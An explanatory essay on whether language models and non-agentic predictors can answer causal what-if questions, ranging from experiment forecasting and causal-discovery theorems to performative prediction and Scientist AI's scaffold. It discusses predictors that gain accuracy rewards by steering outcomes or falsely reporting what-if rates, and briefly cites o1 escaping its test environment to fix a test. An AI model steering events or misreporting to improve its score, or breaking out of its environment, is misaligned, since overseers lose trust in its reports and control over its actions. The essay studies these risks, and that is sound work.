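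Zečević and colleagues are more sceptical. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it suits the training objective. Such a model would be a "causal parrot" that could recite that altitude lowers temperature but couldn't work it out from measurements. They acknowledge that proving this would require tracing the facts in the training data, which is nearly infeasible.

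Their own tests mostly used models that are now obsolete. One set included questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of these questions right without worked examples in the prompt and all of them right with examples. GPT-4 got all of them right without examples, though it may have seen the questions in training. Luminous, a weaker model, got 75% right when given an example, but answering "yes" every time would have earned the same score.

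Newer models do much better on questions that require a calculation. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used newly generated questions in the style of CLadder, a benchmark in which models are given a description of a small causal system and some probabilities, and must work out what follows. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 78.8% and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 81.4%. GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 57% to 97% across ten types of question. More capable models have been released since, so the best score would probably be higher now.

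A model can't look up the answer to a newly generated question, so these results count against the strict version of the parrot claim. But CLadder's questions state what causes what, which a planner often doesn't know. Forecasting real experiments is a better test because the model has to supply the causal knowledge itself.

### Forecasting experiments that nobody had reported

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers under each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

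The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted online by its training cutoff, so it was not just recalling results. The correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

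A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but the predicted sizes may be wrong. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose two messages would really raise support for a policy by 2 and 4 points, and the model predicts 4 and 8. A planner would correctly choose the second message. But if a campaign is worth its cost only when it raises support by at least 5 points, the planner would wrongly decide to run it.

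GPT-4 was less reliable when an effect depended on circumstances. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A clinic that wants to treat only the patients who would benefit needs to know about interactions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), the model predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, the model did worse on studies that were about gender or took place outside Western countries.

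Vivalt (2026) reports the most recent test in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Economists often register a description of a trial before they know its results. Vivalt gave these descriptions to language models without internet access and asked them to predict the size of each treatment effect. The results first became public after the models' training cutoffs. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and GPT-6 Astra, which has the latest cutoff, answered 862 questions from 21 of those papers.

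Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. In the invented clinic, where 64% of patients recover, that would be about 2.5 percentage points. Models A and B disagree by 27 points about the effect of treatment (a gain of 15 against a loss of 12), so a forecast this accurate would easily tell them apart. The average squared errors on the 862 questions were as follows:

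| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of this error is random variation in the trials themselves, which no forecaster could predict. On questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting zero. Astra also exaggerated much less than GPT-4. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations larger, the actual effect was about 0.09 larger on average.

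Leaked results could make the forecasts look too good. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. As a further check, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample. On the remaining papers, the models still did better than a forecast based on the average effect.

Most of Astra's forecasts were close, but a few were far off. If every error had been 0.053, the average squared error would have been 0.003 instead of 0.021. Across the models, a few badly predicted papers account for much of the error, so the results that would most surprise a planner may also be the hardest to forecast. For five of the six models, the range that should contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83% of them, and wider ranges usually went with larger errors, so a planner would have some warning.

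The sample probably favours the models. Each trial had a detailed description written by researchers who had already chosen a plausible intervention and a way to measure its effect, and trials with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Vivalt also discarded most of the 14,103 original questions, largely because the papers reported no matching result. The models' accuracy may also partly reflect how predictable much economic research is.

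These results also don't test pure prediction cleanly, because developers usually train such models further with feedback on the models' outputs. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that experimental records are useful. They trained language models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. For entirely new studies, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better.

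### What a price reveals about the shop

A model may contain the knowledge needed to answer a what-if question and still answer a different one. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a grocery shopper and tested 40 products at prices from zero to twice the usual level. When they raised a product's price in the prompt, the model's responses also implied that the customer had paid more for it last time, that a competing product cost more and that the product had a later expiry date.

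These are sensible guesses about an ordinary shop, where a high price often means that everything is expensive and a low one may mean that the food is about to expire. But they invalidate an experiment, which should change only the price. The researchers wanted P(purchase | do(price)), but their prompt could be read as a request for P(purchase | price).

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the answer. Suppose half of customers buy a product when it and its rival both cost $4. That share falls by 10 percentage points for each dollar the product costs more than its rival, and rises by 10 for each dollar it costs less. It falls by another 20 points if the product is near its expiry date.

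| Price in the prompt | Customers who buy if only the price changes | What the model also assumes | Customers who buy in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 70% | Rival costs $2.50, product near expiry | 35% |
| $4 | 50% | Rival costs $4 | 50% |
| $6 | 30% | Rival costs $5.50 | 45% |

The simulated customers respond correctly to everything they believe about the shop, but a planner would conclude that cutting the price to $2 loses customers. Gui and Toubia found this pattern in GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers, whose purchases first rose with price and then fell. In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell steadily as the price rose.

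The obvious remedy is to specify the missing details, as a doctor might record severity, but a simulated customer may then pay too much attention to a detail that the prompt mentions. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things too. Adding more personal details about the customers improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

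Telling the model about the experiment worked better. The revised prompt said that the price came at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. This implied that the price revealed nothing about the shop. Errors fell for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with reductions ranging from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of customers who buy fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, so the original prompt was only part of the problem.

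Training on people's survey answers about other products reduced the error much further, to 13 points without the description of the experiment and 11 with it. The description mattered more when the researchers added ordinary Amazon purchase records to the training data. The error was then 23 points when neither the training nor the test prompts described the experiment, and 12 when both did. As with the two clinics' identical records, accurate prediction depended on knowing which figures came from random assignment.

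Better models alone will not remove this problem. If a prompt could mean either "the shop happens to charge $6" or "someone sets the price to $6", no single answer can be right for both. Vivalt's models had an advantage because they were given descriptions of planned experiments, nearly all of which used random assignment. A planner can get the same advantage by stating who will impose the action, how they will choose when or where to impose it, and what will stay the same.

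Realistic answers also don't guarantee correct treatment effects, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. Gui and Toubia cite simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments that predicted individuals' answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

### Which questions the written record covers

The written record is most useful for actions that several independent teams have already tested on similar people. It can also support forecasts about new versions of familiar actions, such as a reworded message or another school phone ban (one of the policies in Vivalt's initial sample), because the model can combine what people have learned from related experiments.

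Questions about one person are harder to answer, because trials mainly report averages. Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, but Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that the twins do not yet reproduce those people's views.

New technologies lack the evidence that makes these forecasts work. A model trained only on text from before 2000 could have learned from accounts of televisions and telephones in schools, but not from accounts of pupils with smartphones. Two theories of how smartphones affect learning could both have fitted everything in that text and still predicted opposite results. The problem is less severe when a new technology works through known mechanisms, as with a drug that chemically resembles older ones.

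A policy may be new to one country but familiar elsewhere. In the invented economy, a model trained on accounts of other countries with 6% inflation, or of Lucas's argument, could predict that the gain in output would not last. The record is much less helpful if no country has tried anything similar. A small trial would not supply the missing evidence, just as a trial of one self-driving car does not show the effect of a whole fleet. Giving extra money to a few hundred households will not change national prices or wages, but a nationwide programme could.

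The model's estimate of its uncertainty might not reveal the error. Vivalt could check the 80% ranges because the trials eventually produced results. A planner considering the first policy of its kind has no comparable results to show whether the range is wide enough.

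## Whether someone must experiment, and whether it must be an agent

When existing records do not cover an action, a planner needs new evidence. The claim that somebody must then impose the action and see what happens is separate from the claim that a goal-directed system must decide what to try. People often merge the two and conclude that only an AI agent could answer what-if questions reliably. A hospital can accept that it needs a trial and still have a committee choose which treatments to test and a coin flip decide which patients get them.

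### A trial with 200 patients

A small experiment can distinguish Model A from Model B, even though unlimited ordinary records cannot. Suppose the invented clinic randomly assigns 100 patients to treatment and 100 to no treatment. The treated group's recovery rate should be 15 percentage points higher if Model A is true, and 12 points lower if Model B is true. Chance would typically shift the observed difference by about 7 points (one standard deviation), so the two predictions are about four standard deviations apart. If the clinic accepts Model A when the treated group does at least 2 points better, and Model B otherwise, it will pick the wrong model about 2% of the time.

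The trial can also overcome a bad prior. If 70 treated and 55 untreated patients recover, that result is about 3,100 times as probable under Model A as under Model B. A predictor that started with odds of 1,024 to one for Model B would then have odds of about three to one for Model A.

Telling Model A from Model C, in which treatment has no effect, takes about 330 patients per group for the same error rate, because the two predictions are closer together. Trials can also harm patients by withholding treatment. If Model A is true, about 15 more of the 100 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. Some actions, such as setting a national inflation target, can't be tested on a small scale.

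### How many experiments a causal diagram takes

A planner may need to know how dozens of variables affect one another. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments this takes. They assumed no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and enough data in each experiment to show exactly which variables are related.

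Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If another variable still depends on it directly, the causal arrow must run from the randomised variable to the other one. If not, there may be no arrow, or the randomisation may have cut one running in the opposite direction. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs data in which the other variable is randomised or neither is.

It is much quicker to randomise many variables at once, each independently. Take eight variables and number them from 000 to 111 in binary. One experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, another does the same for the second digit, and another for the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises exactly one of them. Variable 111 is randomised every time, so the researcher also needs a round of ordinary observation to find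 the arrows pointing into it. Eberhardt and colleagues count that round as an experiment, which gives a total of log₂(N) + 1 for N variables, rounded down:

| Variables | Experiments if only one variable is randomised at a time | Experiments if any number can be |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

If researchers can randomise at most eight of the 64 variables at once, 19 experiments are enough.

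These totals are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables is connected and the researcher happens to start with the variables that have the most causes. When researchers randomise one variable at a time, choosing each experiment based on earlier results can't reduce the worst-case total. It can reduce the number of experiments in easier cases, because early results may make later experiments unnecessary. But a researcher could write down the binary scheme in advance and follow it without making any further choices.

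The totals count experiments rather than observations, and each experiment might need thousands of patients. They also don't apply when common causes are hidden, such as unrecorded severity. For that case, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that it would always be enough to run N experiments that each change one variable, or 2 log₂(N) that each change many at once.

### Why tools might lose to agents

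Karnofsky's tool AI would calculate the best action but leave people to carry it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such tools for two reasons. The first is economic, because a person who approves every decision slows the system down. If approval takes half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. The second is that agents will learn better, because the methods that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next.

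Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't establish how large any advantage is.

Choosing each test after seeing the results of earlier ones can save a lot of work. Suppose a drug has 1,024 possible doses, and every dose above some unknown threshold works while every dose below it fails. A researcher who tests the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on will find the lowest effective dose in 10 tests, but one who has to choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

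The gain in clinical trials is smaller. Gwern notes that researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop it after a fraction of the usual number of patients. At the invented clinic, stopping as soon as the evidence favoured Model A or Model B strongly enough would take about 45 patients per group on average, instead of 100, with the same 2% error rate. If Model A is true, that would reduce the number of recoveries lost in the trial from about 15 to about 7.

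But a nurse with a printed sheet of instructions could follow either of these procedures. Gwern defines agency broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process, so a rule for picking the next dose also counts. People who propose non-agentic predictors are worried about systems that pursue goals in the wider world. The statistical examples show that adaptive choice is useful, but they don't show that a goal-pursuing system has to make the choices.

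### Scoring experiments without choosing them

A predictor can help people choose experiments by estimating how much each proposal would reduce its uncertainty. In the search for the lowest effective dose, testing the middle dose is expected to provide one bit of information, while testing the lowest dose is expected to provide about 0.01 bits. People who always ran the test with the highest estimate would find the answer in 10 tests. Eberhardt and colleagues cite 2001 work by Murphy and by Tong and Koller on a similar method for choosing the intervention that would reveal most about a causal diagram.

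At the clinic, the same method can mislead if the true model is missing from the predictor's list. If the predictor gives Models A and B equal weight, another ordinary record does not help tell them apart. Imposing treatment on a randomly chosen patient gives about 0.011 bits of information, and withholding it gives about 0.017, because the models disagree more about untreated patients. Someone who followed only these scores would therefore withhold treatment from all 200 patients in the trial. If Model C were true, about 64% of them would recover, and the predictor would then favour Model B over Model A by about five to one. An ordinary randomised trial with two groups protects against this error because it would find roughly equal recovery rates, a sign that neither model is right.

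The scores also don't include the patients' welfare, so people would have to weigh the information against the harm. Product development already divides the work this way. IFT's *Can AI Predict Deliciousness* describes a plant-based yogurt project in which an AI agent selected seven ingredients and an optimisation algorithm proposed three initial recipes. Researchers then made the yogurts and had a panel rate them.

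Someone still has to think of good experiments, and AI systems may eventually do this better than people. Suppose an AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate program ran them, and it was twice as efficient with computing power as the best human experts. If its efficiency then doubled every three months, it would be 32 times as efficient as those experts after a year.

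Relying on people to design experiments would then be expensive, which would support Gwern's case. But the model would not have to run the experiments itself to get this gain. A pure predictor might also choose experiments less well than a model trained to carry out tasks. A system's own uncertainty is not always a good guide to which experiments to run, either. In the block-pushing tests by Kim and colleagues, trying the actions about which the world model was most uncertain did no better than collecting more data of the old kind.

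Keeping people involved slows research proportionally more when experiments are short. If patients take six months to recover and a committee takes two weeks to approve each trial, removing the committee saves about 7% of the time. If an experiment takes a minute on a computer and a person takes an hour to review it, removing the person saves 98%. Gwern's economic argument is therefore much stronger for software research than for medicine.

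Some also argue that tools will become agents whether or not anyone wants them to. *Tools want to become agents* imagines a user asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the user's own resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to give it more to do. That is a reason for caution with open-ended requests. A predictor that only scores five trials proposed by doctors has much less opportunity to recommend a larger role for itself.

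*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence about a system trained only to predict.

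### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

In the theorem's setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a score calculated by a known rule. Before the decision, someone changes the environment by fixing a variable or altering it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The change can also be a random choice among several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. The theorem requires the agent's regret to stay below some limit δ after every change of this kind. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that influences the score, and that no single decision is best in all conditions.

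Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk without first making random decisions to see what happens. Doing this well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

If an agent meets these conditions, an observer can work out the causal diagram and its probabilities just from what the agent decides after each change. The result covers every variable that influences the score, even ones the agent can't see. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition by working backwards from the score. To keep the score high, the agent must know what affects it directly, then what affects those things, and so on. Rare exceptions include a variable that changes the spread of the score but not its average.

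A guessing game based on the invented clinic shows how the observer extracts the model. An agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover, and the guess doesn't affect the patient. The agent knows that there is a probability q that the clinic will impose treatment on a randomly chosen patient and record what happens. Otherwise, the recorded outcome will be "not recovered" regardless. The expected scores are

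guess "recovered": 0.7q

guess "not recovered": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

These are equal when q is 1/1.4, or about 71%. A perfect player guesses "not recovered" below that point and "recovered" above it. An observer who sees the agent switch at 71% can work backward to find that 70% of patients recover with treatment. If the clinic instead withholds treatment with probability q, the agent switches at about 91%, which implies that 55% recover without treatment. The two rates differ, so treatment must affect recovery. An agent that mistook the raw recovery rates for the effects of treatment would switch at 86% and 71%, and the observer would learn that it believed the rates were 58% and 70%.

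The observer learns less from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points per guess, the observer can only narrow the recovery rate to between about 67% and 74% with treatment, and between about 52% and 58% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still detect the effect. Once regret can exceed 0.12 points, the ranges may overlap, and the observer could miss the effect. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and that the recovered diagram may omit weak causal links.

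### Agents that change their environment

The guessing game leaves out the effects of actions on the environment, which planners care about most. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to cases that include these effects. They also show that, under some conditions, one adaptable agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

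The method for extracting the model in their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), assumes that the observer already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision. In the paper's example, an AI controls a garden sprinkler and earns a reward for keeping the grass wet without wasting water. The method can recover how the month affects the chance of rain, but the observer must already know how rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet, which is part of what a planner would want to know. The method also needs an agent that always makes the best decision. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), left imperfect agents to future work.

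*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. The agent must see the whole state of the environment and achieve long sequences of subgoals with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ here is a relative shortfall. The agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result.

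For example, the observer could ask about a button that sometimes lights a lamp. The agent has to press it 100 times and can succeed in either of two ways: the lamp lights at most r times, or it lights more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. When r is low, a competent agent will bet on more than r. If it changes its bet when r reaches about 70, the lamp must light about 70% of the time. For goals with up to n steps, the error in the estimate is at most

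√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 70% and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for 100-step goals and 2 points for 1,000-step goals. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain such a model. Richens and colleagues show that knowing its best action for every immediate goal may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The assumption that the agent sees everything rules out hidden confounders such as unrecorded severity. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work to agents that see only part of their environment. Even a perfect model of what follows each action may not show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals in a familiar environment than to cope with a changed environment.

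### Which way the theorems point

These theorems show that agents with certain abilities must contain a model of their environment, but not that anything containing such a model is an agent. For example, a printed table of the clinic's recovery rates under each policy contains the relevant causal knowledge without pursuing any goal.

The theorems also don't show that a system must learn its causal model by acting. They apply regardless of how the agent was trained, and Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Like a predictor, an agent trained only on the clinic's ordinary records couldn't choose between Models A and B.

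Other people's actions, or natural changes, can supply the missing evidence. Richens and Everitt consider a system that has learned how two variables are related but not which causes the other. If one is a disease and the other a symptom, the system could learn more from a place where something has made the disease more common. If the disease causes the symptom, the symptom should be more common there too. The system needs to know what changed, but it doesn't need to have caused the change.

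The experiment by Richens and colleagues is an example of learning a model without pursuing goals. They built a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained each agent's world model on a different record of randomly chosen actions. These interventions were essential to the learning, but the agents used the models to plan only afterwards. When the records grew from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices fell from 0.155 to 0.031 for the longest goals.

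A good causal predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any goal that depends on the variables it covers. A short program could query the predictor about each available action and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The predictor would stay a tool only as long as nobody connected it to such a program, and Gwern argues that people have an economic reason to connect them.

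## When giving the answer changes the outcome

People may act on a predictor's answers even if nobody connects it to a program that acts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. As Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

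This problem affects what-if answers less than it affects ordinary forecasts. Suppose the invented clinic's managers learn from a predictor that 70% of patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone. If the managers then decide to treat everyone, the answer remains correct because it was already conditional on that decision. The problem remains when the answer can affect the outcome in some other way, such as by changing how patients behave, or when publishing the answer is itself the action.

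### Stable, accurate and useful forecasts

Engineers usually retrain a model when the data change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the cycle that results when predictions are performative: engineers fit a model and release it, the data shift in response, and the engineers retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other available model has a lower error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use. These data are interventional because they show what happens when someone uses that particular model.

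A coin adapted from their paper shows the difference. Its chance of landing heads depends partly on the published forecast:

chance of heads = 65% + 0.25 × (forecast − 50%).

A forecast of a 70% chance of heads is stable, because the chance is then exactly 70%. But a forecast of 80% has a lower average squared error (0.205 against 0.210), because it raises the chance of heads to 72.5%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Neither forecast is necessarily best for a planner. A planner who wanted tails would publish 0%, which lowers the chance of heads to 52.5%.

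### An invented bank run

Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether there will be a run on their bank. If the published probability is below 50%, most of them stay calm and the true chance of a run is 10%. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 90%.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.18 |
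| 60% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run are both accurate, with the same error, but choosing between them also determines the likely outcome. With 100 such banks, the first forecast would lead to about 10 runs and the second to about 90. Retraining doesn't help the forecaster choose between them. A forecaster who starts at 40% will see runs at 10% of banks and settle on 10%, while one who starts at 60% will settle on 90%, and both will have excellent records.

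To compare the two forecasts, a planner needs to know what would happen after publishing each, and passive records may not show this. If past forecasters published high probabilities only for weak banks, the banks' weakness confounds the effect of the forecast. If they never published a probability above 50%, the records contain no cases for estimating how depositors would react to one.

In the reverse case, regulators lend the bank money whenever the published probability of a run is 50% or more, which cuts the chance of a run to 10%. Otherwise they do nothing, and the chance is 90%. No published number can be accurate, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 10% and 90% forever. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, which is 40 points too high. A planner who only wants to prevent a run could publish any number from 50% upwards.

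The sudden jump at 50% causes this failure. If the true chance instead fell steadily from 90% to 10% as the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems in 1954 to show that accurate public forecasts can exist. Retraining would also find the 50% forecast in the steady example, because each one-point rise in the forecast lowers the true chance by only 0.8 points. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to the model.

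Perdomo shows that a forecaster who randomises can still be calibrated despite a sudden jump. In the reversed case, the forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. Runs would follow 90% of the first group of forecasts and 10% of the second, so forecasts of about 50% would be right on average. Someone who separated the two groups would see that both were wrong. Depositors would also be much worse off than if the forecaster always published 50%, since half the banks would suffer runs instead of a tenth. Perdomo's general method learns from the outcomes that follow released forecasts, so it needs interventions as well as past records.

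Calibration can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose depositors trust the forecaster so much that the true chance of a run always equals the published number. Forecasts of 50% and 0% are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first is no more informative than a coin toss and the second is never wrong. Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the highest error of all the predictors being compared. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly finds that methods for reaching a stable model can end at the model with the most error.

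### What happens if accuracy earns a reward

A predictor has an incentive to steer events if its training rewards accuracy after its forecasts are released. In the first bank example, suppose the chance of a run when depositors are calm is 20% instead of 10%. Forecasts of 20% and 90% would both be accurate, but their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09. Training for the lowest error would favour 90%, because the outcome is easier to predict when a run is very likely. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose in the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true.

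Changing the scoring rule only partly solves this. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when the report does affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, under fairly mild assumptions. The errors in their simulations were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no events, they could make the error as small as they liked if the forecast had limited influence, but only with rules that weighted accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that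 forecasters have an incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, and proposed a simple class of rules to remove it.

A rule that produces accurate forecasts can still favour one accurate forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider training methods that adjust the forecast to match the outcome probabilities while treating those probabilities as fixed. These methods lead to accurate forecasts without rewarding the predictor for changing the outcome. But the forecast they reach depends on details such as the starting point, so an arbitrary initial setting could determine whether the bank suffers a run.

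Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can also lead it to give false answers to what-if questions. In the clinic, 50% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without it. Suppose a forecaster predicts both rates, the planner chooses the option with the higher predicted rate, and the forecaster is scored against the result. With accurate forecasts, the expected squared error is 0.25 if the planner treats these patients and 0.21 if not. The forecaster can therefore get a better score by claiming that only 20% would recover with treatment. The planner then withholds treatment, and nobody finds out that the claim was false. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, including a proposal that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. This gives every forecast some chance of being tested, but it again means running an experiment.

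### How Scientist AI separates prediction from release

Bengio and colleagues try to keep this incentive out of Scientist AI's training. They treat the released answer as a separate variable from the predictor's estimate and set it with do(). The predictor can then estimate the chance of a run if the system releases 10%, 90%, or nothing. Each question has a single answer under the predictor's posterior, so the training target isn't circular.

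Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning based on those effects. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. In the 20%-or-90% bank example, that choice would favour the version that causes runs. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. People can add effects they later observe to the dataset for a future training run, but not for the current run.

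This does not remove the feedback between one training run and the next. If the first version's forecast of 90% leads to many bank runs, the next version will learn from data full of bank runs. If the data also record the forecasts the system released, the next version can avoid learning that bank runs are common regardless of the forecast, but it will still have no examples of what follows a low forecast.

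Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry between possible futures. They illustrate it with a position that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor with a goal could steer the position without ever being wrong. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry must treat mirror-image situations alike, so if it forecasts a 60% chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must forecast 40% at position −3. It therefore cannot push the position towards 5 from both sides of 0, but it could still push it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A bank run and a quiet week are not mirror images, so the symmetry does little to protect the bank, which has to rely on the ban on rewarding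 consequences.

A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the first bank example, both 10% and 90% satisfy this equation. The scaffold must choose between them using explicit criteria that people have audited, such as a lower predicted chance of some designated harm. If a bank run counts as a harm, it will choose 10%. The guardrail provides a second check by comparing release with silence. If the chance of a run without any forecast were 20%, releasing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 36, so any reasonable threshold would block it.

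If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the reversed example, that number is 50%, although the predictor expects the true chance of a run to be 10% once the forecast is released. That forecast would prevent most runs, but anyone who took it literally would greatly overestimate the risk.

### Small experiments with forecasts

How well the scaffold chooses depends on how accurately the predictor models people's reactions to forecasts. The predictor could learn some of this from the small, deliberately created situations that Bengio and colleagues would add to the training data. For example, volunteers could see a forecast of 30% or 70%, chosen by coin toss, and then decide whether to leave their money in a pretend bank.

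The proposal relies on an experiment, and therefore on more than passive observation in Pearl's narrow sense. The results would still be passive data in the broad sense, unless the researchers used forecasts from an earlier version of the predictor, because those forecasts would have helped produce its successor's data. A game with small stakes may also be a poor guide to how depositors would behave with their savings at risk, or respond to a forecaster that had been right for years.

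### Agency in the surrounding code

In the bank example, a line of code in the scaffold largely determines whether there is a run. That line selects an answer because of its effect on the world, which a non-agentic system is not supposed to do. The predictor may still be non-agentic, but combining it with the scaffold makes an agentic system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system may be agentic, and write that they intend the guardrail to respond to consequences. They aim to put any goals in code that people can inspect, instead of leaving them hidden in the predictor's learned weights.

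This reply is strong in the bank example, because something has to determine which forecast the system releases. Both candidates are accurate, and staying silent also affects the chance of a run. Without an explicit rule, the choice might depend on where the search for an answer started. If the rule is to prefer the accurate forecast with the lower chance of a run, an auditor can read it and object, for instance because preventing a run on an insolvent bank might only let its losses grow. The scaffold is also limited in what it can do, because it has only two accurate forecasts to choose from.

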